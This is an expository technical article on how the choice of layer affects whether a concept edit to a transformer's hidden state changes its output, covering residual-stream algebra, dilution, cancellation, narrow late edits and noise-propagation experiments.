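# How the choice of layer determines whether a hidden-state concept edit changes a model's output

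## Concept edits, layers and how their effect is measured

A concept edit is a change to a neural network's internal state, partway through its computation, meant to make the network compute the rest as if a concept had a different value. The concept might be joy, refusal, or the presence of a fracture in an X-ray. Researchers use concept edits to control what language models write (usually called activation steering), to let a user correct a classifier's mistake, and to test whether a network's output depends on information in its internal state. Networks compute in layers, so every edit must be made at some layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether the output changes at all.

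Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested an edit for joy at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in text, sound and images. They used the same method to build a new vector from neutral towards joyful at each layer, because a direction that stands for joy at one layer need not do so at another. They scaled each vector to 12% of the length of the model's own vector at that layer, added it, and had a separate emotion classifier score the resulting text. The edit had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5, but at layer 18 it raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.194. At layers 25 to 27 it again had almost no effect. In a separate comparison at layer 27, the joy vector raised the score by 0.021 and a random vector of the same length raised it by 0.019.

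In some experiments, edits outside the middle layers have the largest effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a causal score in Llama 3.1 8B of 0.40 for edits at layers 1–10, 0.04 at layers 12–21 and 0.002 at layers 21–30. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) instead reports, in four models, an effect that grows with depth and peaks late. These experiments differ in model, concept, edit and measure, so it helps to specify each before comparing the results.

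### How a transformer builds its output

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. From then on each token position has a hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network holds there at a given layer. Layers do not overwrite this vector. They add to it, and the running sum is known as the residual stream. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use, the hidden state after layer l is

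h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention component, which brings in information from the current and earlier token positions. m(l) is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes each position separately.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state. In the common variant RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An output matrix then turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the hidden state has the same width at every depth, the final normalisation and output matrix also work on intermediate states. The logit lens applies them to an intermediate state to show which tokens already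 score highest at that depth.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 28 unless the layers in between cancel it. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so an added vector may not persist.

### Probes and three kinds of edit

Editing a concept usually requires finding it first. A concept probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict the concept's value from the hidden states of one layer, while the network stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear and computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a learned weight vector and b is a learned bias.

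A good probe score shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that later layers use it. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical image classifier that encodes "animal or vehicle" identically in two neurons, only one of which affects its later layers. A probe can reach perfect accuracy by reading the other neuron, and an edit guided by that probe will change a copy that the later layers don't use.

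**Adding a direction** is the most common edit in language models. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe the standard construction in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, they take 300 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that exhibits the behaviour and one that does not. They run the model on each question with each answer, record a layer's hidden state at the answer letter, and average the differences between the paired states to get that layer's mean-difference direction v. At test time they replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength of the edit and its sign determines whether the edit pushes towards the behaviour or away from it.

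The probe's weight vector can be used instead of v. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried both in speech recognisers. Their probes were trained on standardised features, so the researchers divided each weight by that feature's standard deviation to return to the units of the hidden state. The two directions can differ because a mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, while a probe gives larger weights to features that help tell them apart.

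**Moving the hidden state until the probe outputs a target value** fits the size of the edit to each input. Tucker and colleagues measure the error between the probe's output and the target, then change the hidden state in small steps down the gradient of that error until it is nearly zero or they reach a step limit. They then run the rest of the network on the edited state. With a probe on the third layer of a six-layer image classifier, using the correct "animal or vehicle" label as the target raised accuracy on ten classes from about 51% to 53%. Randomly masking the probe's inputs while training it, which forces it to use all the redundant copies of the label information, raised accuracy to 54%. The gain is modest, but it required no retraining of the classifier.

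**Replacing a state with one from another input** requires neither a probe nor a direction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a word, and copies hidden states at one position from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. At layers 0–17, the copy changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. At layer 27, in cases where the model had obeyed, it raised that probability by 0.38. The paper's explanation for the small effect at layers 0–17 is that later layers can still pick up the instruction from other token positions, so the position of the edit matters as well as the layer. A replacement also carries over everything that differs between the two inputs, not just the concept.

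### A recipe that takes the layer as given

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the probe-guided edit into a general method for making an ordinary network open to correction. Their motivating user is a doctor who looks at a chest X-ray, sees an oedema that the classifier seems to have missed, and wants to tell it so. A concept bottleneck model allows this by design, because its prediction passes through a layer of named concepts that the user can overwrite. Such a model needs concept labels throughout its training data, however, and Laguna and colleagues wanted the same ability in a network that had never seen any. Their method needs only a small labelled validation set:

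1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the hidden state z at one layer.
2. For a new input and desired concept values c′, find a state z′ that is close to z and gives c′ according to the probe. In practice they minimise λ·L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where L is the probe's error, d is a distance (Euclidean in the main experiments) and λ sets how much agreement with c′ counts against staying close.
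3. Feed z′ to the remaining layers and take the new prediction.

For a single concept, a linear probe and an exact match, the second step has a closed form: z′ = z + (c′ − q(z))·w/‖w‖². The nearest acceptable state lies along the probe direction w, at a distance proportional to the gap between the probe's current output q(z) and the target c′. In the linear case, this method therefore amounts to adding a probe direction, with a different rule for the step size.

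Laguna and colleagues also define intervenability as the average prediction error before the edit minus the average error after it. On a dataset of animal photographs, edits with correct concept values improved the predictions of networks that had not been fine-tuned. On chest X-rays, these edits helped only after fine-tuning, which retrained the layers following the edit so that correct concept values would lower the error.

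The three steps do not specify which layer to use. The method starts from a "slice" of the network, a pair of functions in which one computes everything up to the chosen layer and the other computes the rest, and every later step depends on that slice. The X-ray result therefore has two possible explanations. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have relied strongly on the listed findings. But an edit made after the network had already used the findings would produce the same flat curve. Intervenability is a property of a network and a slice together, so it cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. The usual solution is a layer sweep, which repeats the edit at each layer in turn. Hundia and colleagues needed 110 edited runs per behaviour to cover 22 layers at five strengths.

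### Direct, indirect and total effect

The vector added by an edit can travel along the residual stream to the output matrix, and it can also change what later components compute. McGrath and colleagues separate these two routes with definitions from causal inference. The *total effect* is the change in the output when later components run on the edited state. The *direct effect* is the change when every later component is held at its original output. The *indirect effect* is the change that remains when the edited site is restored to its original value but later components keep their outputs from the edited run.

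Suppose a logit is the sum of x, the contribution of the edited layer, and m, the contribution of one later layer, which computes m = 3 − x/2. The edit changes x from 2 to 6.

| Run | x | m | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| Edit, later layer fixed | 6 | 2 | 8 | +4 (direct) |
| Edit, later layer free | 6 | 0 | 6 | +2 (total) |
| x restored, later layer as in the edited run | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 (indirect) |

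The later layer cancels half of the edit. If it computed m = 4 − x instead, the total effect would be zero while the direct effect stayed at +4. An experimenter who looked only at the output would then conclude that the edit had done nothing. Such offsetting is called self-repair when later components make up for the removal or alteration of an earlier one. An edit in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero has no direct effect, but it can still have a large total effect if it changes what later layers compute.

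In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the logit is a plain sum. In a real transformer they add up only approximately, because the final normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that changes when any part of the vector changes. McGrath and colleagues keep this divisor at its original value when they compute direct effects. An edit at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the current prediction, because only attention can carry information between positions. An edit to the final hidden state has no indirect effect on the prediction at that position, because no layers follow it. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes a vector at the last layer that worked much like token substitution, making the model open its answer with words such as "Step".

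*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a related test that adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between made in response. In all fourteen cases that had shown a clear effect, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late, around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. So for most of the network's depth, those changes could not sustain the effect without the vector. This does not show that the vector had a large direct effect, because the layers after the subtraction might also have responded to it if it had stayed.

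### What counts as a successful edit

A concept edit can change a probe's reading, change the output as intended, or merely make the output worse, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. Bourrel and colleagues report an edit that changed the probe's reading without changing the output as intended. They edited the speech recogniser Wav2Vec2 on recordings from male speakers, whose words it got wrong more often, pushing the hidden state towards "female". One layer later, a probe classified 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8.09% without the edit, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.760% to 36.879%. By the final layer, the shares classified as female with and without the edit were within a percentage point of each other, so the change had largely disappeared.

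Fading does not explain every such mismatch. After a similar edit in Whisper, another recogniser, 96.53% of recordings were still classified as the target class at the last encoder layer, compared with 5.13% without the edit, yet the word error rate fell by only 0.237 percentage points. The more likely explanation is that speaker sex, though detectable in the hidden state, did not cause most of the errors.

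Distinguishing an intended change from damage requires measuring both how much a model's predictions change and how they change. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, between a model's predictions with and without an edit. Random vectors of the same length produced about half as much divergence as the real edit. Much of the overall change can therefore come from noise, which is why random controls matter. The entropy and confidence of the predictions helped distinguish the real edit from the random ones, since only the real edit moved them in a consistent direction.

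Researchers usually have another language model grade generated text. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, have the grader give separate scores from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. They then take the harmonic mean, so a zero on any one of them makes the combined score zero. Their best settings averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 in three models. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, score the concept and the quality separately. In one of their models, the concept appeared most often in text at 0.4 of the tested strength range, where fluency had dropped to about three quarters of its normal level.

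The effect of layer is thus hard to separate from the effect of strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for an idealised model that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, while the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. A layer can look inert because the edit there was either too weak or far too strong. Many experimenters therefore scale the edit to the typical length of the hidden state at each layer, as Scherbakov and colleagues do, but this choice can also affect the results. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion edits in three models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. The effects were strongest between 0.25 and 0.50 and weaker near the output. The paper notes that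 this ranking holds only under its scaling, and that edits of a fixed absolute length could rank the layers differently.

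## What the arithmetic of the residual stream predicts

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a few lines of algebra give the exact fate of an edit. Let f_k stand for everything that layer k adds, attention and MLP together, as a function of the incoming state, so that h(k) = h(k−1) + f_k(h(k−1)). Now add a vector v to the state after layer l, with the edit's strength already multiplied in, and mark the edited run with a prime. Taimeskhanov and colleagues follow the edited run to the last layer, L. The state there equals h(l), plus the added vector, plus everything that layers l+1 to L write in that run. The unedited final state has the same form without the vector, and subtracting it leaves

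h′(L) − h(L) = v + Σ [f_k(h′(k−1)) − f_k(h(k−1))], with k running from l+1 to L.

The final displacement is therefore the vector v plus the change in each later layer's output. This is exact for an edit of any size. The v term produces the direct effect, and the changes in output are the later layers' responses. At token positions that the experimenter did not edit, there is no v term and only the responses remain.

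The displacement vanishes from the final state only if the responses add up to −v. An edit can also fail when its displacement remains, because the displacement is tiny next to the rest of the stream, later layers write the original concept back in from elsewhere, or nothing downstream is sensitive to that direction.

Predicting the effect of an edit from this formula requires further assumptions about how the layers respond. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that an edit at one layer changes the output of every later layer in non-linear ways, because of the MLPs, the normalisation steps and attention to other tokens. Writing the final state as a sum does not make those changes predictable, since even a network without residual connections has a final state of this form, with a weight of one on the last layer's output and zero on all the others.

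### The approximation for small edits

The usual assumption is that the edit is small. A layer's response is then roughly J_k times the displacement that reaches it, where J_k, the layer's Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. Each layer passes on the incoming displacement and adds this response, so

h′(L) − h(L) ≈ (I + J_L)(I + J_(L−1)) … (I + J_(l+1)) v.

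The identity matrix I carries the displacement unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route through the remaining layers. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, do this for a three-layer linear network and get eight terms: one that skips every layer, three that pass through one layer, three through two, and one through all three. In a 28-layer model, an edit after layer 5 has 2²³ (about 8.4 million) such routes to the output, while an edit after layer 26 has four.

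If the Jacobians are close to zero, only the route that skips every layer matters, and the edit arrives as v. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect this deep in a network. It uses an earlier theorem which assumes that inputs and weights follow independent Gaussian distributions and that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth. Under those assumptions, deep layers approach the identity, so their output is nearly equal to their input. Trained weights are not independent Gaussians, so real models may show this tendency but are not guaranteed to.

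*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms the approximation neglects scale with the square of the edit's size, so doubling the edit roughly quadruples the error. The approximation can still be useful some distance from the starting point. *FishBack* (2026) describes a steering method that moves the hidden state in 30 steps, using the Jacobian from the starting point throughout. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because noise in the new estimates caused more error than the outdated derivatives did.

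For very large edits the approximation fails completely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the later layers' combined output stays within a fixed bound however large the strength α becomes, because each component normalises its input before using it. Later layers can therefore neutralise only edits of moderate size. Making the edit very large doesn't help an experimenter, though, because in the limit the logits depend only on the added vector and the output matrix, not on the prompt or the edit layer. The same huge vector, added at every token position, would give the same output from layer 5 as from layer 25. The choice of layer would then matter only because it determines which vector is computed. At high strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the words made likely by mid-to-late-layer edits were more closely tied to the concept than those made likely by early-layer edits.

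### Dilution

First, an early edit can lose its effect because the hidden state grows relative to it. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the hidden state's length at ordinary token positions grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over thirty layers, that multiplies the length by 1.045³⁰, or about 3.7. If the layers merely carry the edit along, an edit that starts at 10% of the hidden state's length is about 2.7% of it thirty layers later. To be 10% at that point, it would have to start at about 37%, which is large enough to disturb nearby layers.

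Relative size matters because attention and MLP components in most current language models read a normalised copy of the stream (pre-norm). The longer the stream, the more RMSNorm shrinks a small change perpendicular to it. Figliolia and Millidge describe this geometrically, as the same update turning a longer stream through a smaller angle. A perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, and one of length 370 by about 1.5 degrees. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a related asymmetry, in which the stream's length has little effect on what a layer computes from an unedited stream but strongly affects the gradients. Since a gradient measures the response to a very small edit, the stream's length also affects how strongly a layer responds to editing.

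The residual stream should grow as layers repeatedly add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers the mildest plausible case, in which every layer adds an independent vector of the same length. The stream's length then grows with the square root of the number of layers. If the layers instead add vectors that point the same way as the stream, as Figliolia and Millidge expect early in training, the length grows roughly in proportion to depth. How fast an early edit shrinks relative to the stream depends on which growth law holds. The table gives the relative size left after thirty layers for an edit that starts at 10% of the stream's length, assuming later layers don't respond to it.

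| Growth of the stream's length | Edit at layer 5, read at layer 35 | Edit at layer 15, read at layer 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% per layer | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| With the square root of depth | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| In proportion to depth | 1.4% | 3.3% |

If the residual stream's norm grows by a constant percentage per layer, how much an edit shrinks relative to the stream depends only on the number of layers it passes through. Under the other two growth laws, the edit shrinks especially fast in the first layers, because the stream's norm is still small there and each addition increases it by a larger fraction.

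The stream also grows in newer models, though not always at a steady rate. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports exponential growth in ordinary pre-norm models with 1.3 billion parameters, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports near-exponential growth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the stream, mostly on ten grade-school maths problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew rapidly. The layers' relative contributions were steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions had a similar drop. Later layers contributed relatively more in the Qwen 3 models than in the Llama models, and in Qwen 3 32B they contributed more than the early layers. GPT2-XL's 4.5% therefore illustrates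 the mechanism but should not be assumed for other models.

A layer's relative contribution is also a poor guide to how much it dilutes an edit, because it ignores direction, so the stream's length should be measured instead. A layer that writes a vector 30% as long as the stream, at a cosine of −0.1 to it, lengthens the stream by only 1.5%, while a vector 5% as long as the stream and pointing in the same direction lengthens it by 5%.

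Dilution alone is a weak explanation for why an early edit has no effect on the output. Dilution affects everything written early, including the network's own representation of the concept, and models evidently use information from early layers. It also shrinks only the v term in the displacement formula. If a layer soon after the edit responds to v, its response can be much larger than what remains of v, and later layers can build on it.

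Some designers have changed the residual connection to counter dilution, which also changes the arithmetic. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, using weights that each layer computes from the input. A later layer then receives an edit to an earlier layer's output multiplied by its weight for that output, which may be close to zero. The edit can also change the weights. According to an explainer with the same title, the released Kimi Linear model, whose architecture the team used for its largest test, still uses ordinary addition. DeepSeek V4 uses another design, *mHC*, with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them. An experimenter editing such a model has to specify which stream receives the vector and replace the identity in the displacement formula with the mixing matrices.

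### Cancellation and recomputation

Later layers can also cancel part of the edit. In the small-edit approximation, a layer does this to a displacement v when J_k v points partly in the direction of −v. If every layer removes a fifth of the displacement that reaches it, 80% remains after one layer, 33% after five and about 1% after twenty.

Csordás and colleagues found some circumstantial support for this in the first half of the network. They measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing what is already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening it. In Llama 3.1 70B, after the first few layers, most layers in the first half had negative values, and the sign changed near the middle. An early edit therefore has to pass through a stretch of layers that mostly erase, while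 an edit made after the middle does not.

However, a layer can erase part of the stream without cancelling the edit. If it writes the same vector −c in the edited and unedited runs, it may shorten the stream, but that vector drops out of the displacement formula. To cancel the edit, a layer must write something different because the edit is there. Cosines from unedited runs cannot show whether this happens, and Csordás and colleagues add that any layer erasing one feature while writing another will distort the measure. Direct evidence requires experiments that alter one component and measure how later ones compensate.

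Cancellation will probably also be incomplete. Figliolia and Millidge stress that normalisation removes the stream's length from what a component reads. The component can therefore match its output to the typical length across tokens, but not to the length at a particular token, so an output meant to remove a vector will undershoot at some positions and overshoot at others.

Recomputation can cancel an edit's effect even when the displacement is fully preserved. Suppose that a positive number along some direction means "sad" and a negative one means "happy", and that the state after layer 5 is +1. An edit changes it to −1, a displacement of −2. The earlier words of the prompt describe a funeral, so attention at layer 10 adds +5 in both the edited and unedited runs. The unedited state is now +6 and the edited state is +4. The displacement is still −2, as the formula requires, but both states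 are positive, so a later layer that responds to the sign will process both as sad. An experimenter who measured only the displacement would conclude that the edit had survived, even though the output would show no effect.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* explained its weak early edits in this way. Csordás and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how long later layers keep using other token positions. They replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state that carries no information about the problem, and measured the change in the model's answer. On a simple arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, after which replacing them had little effect. So later layers were still using those positions for about half of the network's depth, and an early edit at the answer position alone would have come before much of that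 information arrived. The Qwen 3 models used them for longer. In Qwen 3 32B, most movement of information between tokens seemed to start only around layer 40.

Editing every position solves only part of the problem. Attention at the next layer then reads edited states everywhere, but a vector that moves each token's state from "sad" towards "happy" leaves the facts about the funeral in place, and later layers can infer sadness from them again. This should matter more for the mood of a passage, which a model can rebuild from many words, than for an arbitrary fact that the prompt mentions once, for which the model may have only one source.

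### Directions that later layers barely read

An edit can also reach every later layer intact but still change almost nothing because J_k v is close to zero throughout. The unused copy of "animal or vehicle" in the hypothetical image classifier is an example.

However, few directions are completely unread. A component first multiplies the normalised state by a weight matrix, so a direction is unread only if the matrix maps it to zero. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a matrix of full rank has no such directions. It is therefore more useful to distinguish directions that affect the output strongly from those that affect it only slightly.

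Results from *FishBack* suggest that the model's output is sensitive to few directions. The method estimates how small changes to a hidden state alter the output distribution and keeps the 50 directions with the largest effect. Fifty was well above the effective number of directions at every layer. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a random vector would have on average 50/4,096, or 1.2%, of its squared length within any given set of 50 directions. The sensitive directions can change with the input, so an edit direction that works on one prompt may have almost no effect on another. Because the calculation concerns small changes, it does not establish whether a large edit along a seemingly inert direction would move the state to a point where the output is more sensitive.

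Lengthening the hidden state without changing its direction has almost no effect on the next component's input, because normalisation removes the difference in length. The normalised state would be identical but for a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The extra length affects later computation only by making subsequent layers' additions smaller in comparison. This matters for mean-difference directions, which may partly reflect a difference in length or lie partly along the typical hidden state. That part of the vector counts towards the edit's measured strength but does little to change what the next layer computes.

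### Why late edits are narrow

A late edit avoids most of these losses because few layers remain to dilute, cancel or overwrite it. That also leaves few layers to compute anything from it. An edit after layer l has L − l attention components left to carry the change to other token positions. An edit after the last layer has none, and the final displacement is exactly v.

The effect on the output is then easy to calculate. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of token z changes by w_z·v, where w_z is that token's row in the output matrix. The odds between tokens a and b are multiplied by exp((w_a − w_b)·v) in every context. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also find that steering multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that does not depend on the prompt. Suppose the factor for "wonderful" against "the" is 20. Odds of 1 to 2 become 10 to 1, which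 makes "wonderful" the more likely word. Odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 500, a change that a reader would probably never notice. The final normalisation makes the effect stronger in some contexts than in others, but it does not change which tokens the vector favours. An edit at an earlier layer can favour different words in different sentences, because later layers can combine it with the context.

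In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at one layer of a frozen model, rewarding correct answers to maths problems, and repeated this for each layer. They then compared the average displacement that each vector caused in the final state. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the displacements from all layers but the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's displacement had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. The last layer's vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer.

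A narrow edit can still have a large effect. That last-layer vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. Appending "To" to each prompt, with no edit, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The model takes its own first word as input when it generates the rest of the answer, so the edit affected later words through the text, even though no layers remained after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the favoured word was "Step", the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. A late edit can thus be useful when a particular word shapes the rest of the answer, and a test that measures only the next token will miss this.

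Even one additional layer makes a difference. In the Qwen model, the vector for the second-to-last layer gave a larger gain than the last-layer vector. When Sinii and colleagues added it after the final layer instead, so that no layer could process it, the gain shrank to about that of the last-layer vector. When they added it between the final layer's attention and MLP, more than half of the gain remained, and a new vector trained for that spot matched the original result. So most of the extra gain came from the MLP's processing of the vector, and little from attention. The vector now favoured words about working through a problem, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as the opening "To".

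Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at all positions up to a chosen token and measured the effect on later positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the later positions, apart from some special layers near the top. The same layers still mattered for predictions at their own positions, so the second half seems to mostly refine the current prediction and contribute little to future ones. This suggests that an edit made after the middle of the model will tend to affect only its own position, even though many attention layers remain. The evidence is indirect because skipping a layer removes its normal output, whereas a concept edit adds something that later attention may respond to differently.

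### A toy network with a peak in the middle

An example with invented numbers shows how wash-out and narrowness can together favour the middle layers. Suppose an edit moves a concept's value by 4, each layer keeps 80% of the deviation, and only layers 18 to 22 use the concept. An edit at layer 5 passes through thirteen steps before layer 18 and arrives as 4 × 0.8¹³, or 0.22. An edit at layer 17 arrives as 3.2. An edit at layer 24 comes after every layer that uses the concept. A sweep would therefore show almost no effect early, a peak at layer 17 and no effect late. In a real transformer, the edit at layer 24 would still reach the output matrix, which this example leaves out.

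Changing the fraction that each layer keeps changes the result:

| Deviation kept per layer | Edit at layer 5, on arrival at layer 18 | Edit at layer 17, on arrival at layer 18 | Edit at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 3.2 | Never used |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | Never used |
| 120% | 42.8 | 4.8 | Never used |

If layers preserve the deviation, all edits before layer 18 work equally well, which gives a plateau instead of a peak. If layers enlarge it, the earliest edit is the strongest. The peak also moves with the layers that use the concept. If those are layers 8 to 12 and 80% of the deviation is kept, the best place to edit would be layer 7. If the output matrix responds strongly to the edit direction, the largest effect may come from an edit at the very end. The arithmetic is therefore compatible with the middle peak for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the early peak for hierarchical concepts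 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the late peaks found in other models.

The algebra allows an edit's effect to peak in the middle layers, but it doesn't determine at which layer. That depends on how much of a given displacement each layer preserves and on which layers respond to the concept. Both can vary with the model, the concept, the prompt and the size of the edit. Experiments that follow a change through later layers have found that these layers sometimes amplify it and sometimes absorb it.

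## Experiments that follow a change through later layers

Researchers can measure how a change develops through a trained network by altering the hidden state at one layer, running the remaining layers, and comparing the altered and original states at each later layer. Much of this work uses random noise, partly because engineers who compress models need to know how far an error at one layer spreads. Random noise carries no concept, so these experiments can show whether a change grows or shrinks, but not whether a concept edit keeps its meaning.

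### Noise at different depths

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights and so introduces an error at every pruned layer. They added random noise to the output of one layer of the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B and measured the relative drift at every later layer. Relative drift is the length of the difference between the disturbed and original states, divided by the length of the original state.

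Jing and colleagues first added noise at 1% of the hidden state's length, about the size of error that pruning causes. Drift from early layers mostly grew, while drift from middle and late layers steadily shrank, though middle layers only a few positions apart could differ substantially. When they cut the noise to 0.01% and injected it at layers 1, 12 and 24, the drift grew in every case, even from layers where drift from the larger noise had shrunk. Noise of intermediate size gave a gradual transition between the two patterns, which they take as evidence against a numerical artefact.

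They propose that each layer multiplies a tiny change by its Jacobian, and the product of many Jacobians enlarges it. A larger change also engages the non-linear parts of the network, such as normalisation and the softmax in attention, which push the state back towards its usual path. They call this the most plausible mechanism but did not isolate it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) calculated Jacobians separately for the parts of a transformer. Attention and the feed-forward network expanded small disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteracted the expansion.

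Relative drift can fall without any layer removing the noise, because a lengthening stream dilutes it. Jing and colleagues also found that the angle between the disturbed and original states shrank. They interpret this as the network actively rotating the state back, but dilution would shrink the angle too. However, dilution cannot explain the whole pattern, because the relative drift from the 0.01% noise rose in the same lengthening stream. Later layers must therefore respond proportionally less to 1% noise than to 0.01% noise.

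Concept edits are usually larger than either, so results at 1% may not carry over to them.

### Changes of angle and changes of length

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) tested this in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, by moving the hidden state the same distance in two ways. The state was either rotated in a random direction with its length kept fixed, or stretched or shrunk with its direction kept fixed. When the distance was 5, roughly 20–30% of the state's typical length, the difference from the original run had grown 24.8-fold to 123.8 by the final layer after rotations, and 7.8-fold to 38.9 after length changes.

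These figures overstate the growth of a single edit, because Vardhan and Teja repeated the change at every layer from 8 to 15. Eight independent changes of length 5 would add up to a length of about 14 (5 × √8) if the layers passed them on unaltered.

| | Rotations | Length changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved at each of layers 8–15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference at layer 15 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| Difference at final layer | 123.8 | 38.9 |
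| Growth after layer 15 | 3.4-fold | 3.1-fold |

Between layers 8 and 15, the network seems to have amplified the rotations, while the length changes ended close to what simple addition would give. After the pushes stopped, both differences grew at nearly the same rate. This growth is measured in absolute terms, not relative to the stream, so it cannot be compared directly with the drift in LLaMA-2-7B.

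The rotations raised the model's loss, the standard measure of next-token error, by 3.76 from a baseline of 4.11, while length changes raised it by 0.70. When Vardhan and Teja restored the original attention outputs, they removed 28% of the increase from rotations and 15% of the increase from length changes, so rotations probably do part of their damage by changing which tokens attend to which. Rotations are not more harmful in every transformer, however. In TinyLlama, small length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation matters, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.

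### Activation plateaus

Another kind of experiment gradually changes one natural hidden state into another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They took each prompt's hidden state at the last token after the first layer, inserted 50 blends of the two, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

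With dissimilar prompts, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped within a few steps to nearly the other prompt's result, and then hardly changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. With similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed at a nearly even rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of hidden states divides into stable regions that roughly follow differences in meaning. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. Blending after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still contained a jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

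Plateaus are compatible with the growth of tiny noise because the two experiments use different scales. Noise of 0.01% that grows tenfold is still only 0.1% of the hidden state, which would look flat on a graph whose full height is the difference between two prompts' outputs.

A concept edit can also fail because it is too weak to leave a plateau. An edit that stops just short of the plateau's boundary has almost no effect, while a slightly stronger one can change the output completely. Plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the change from the measurement, so an early edit may need to be larger relative to the hidden state than a later one.

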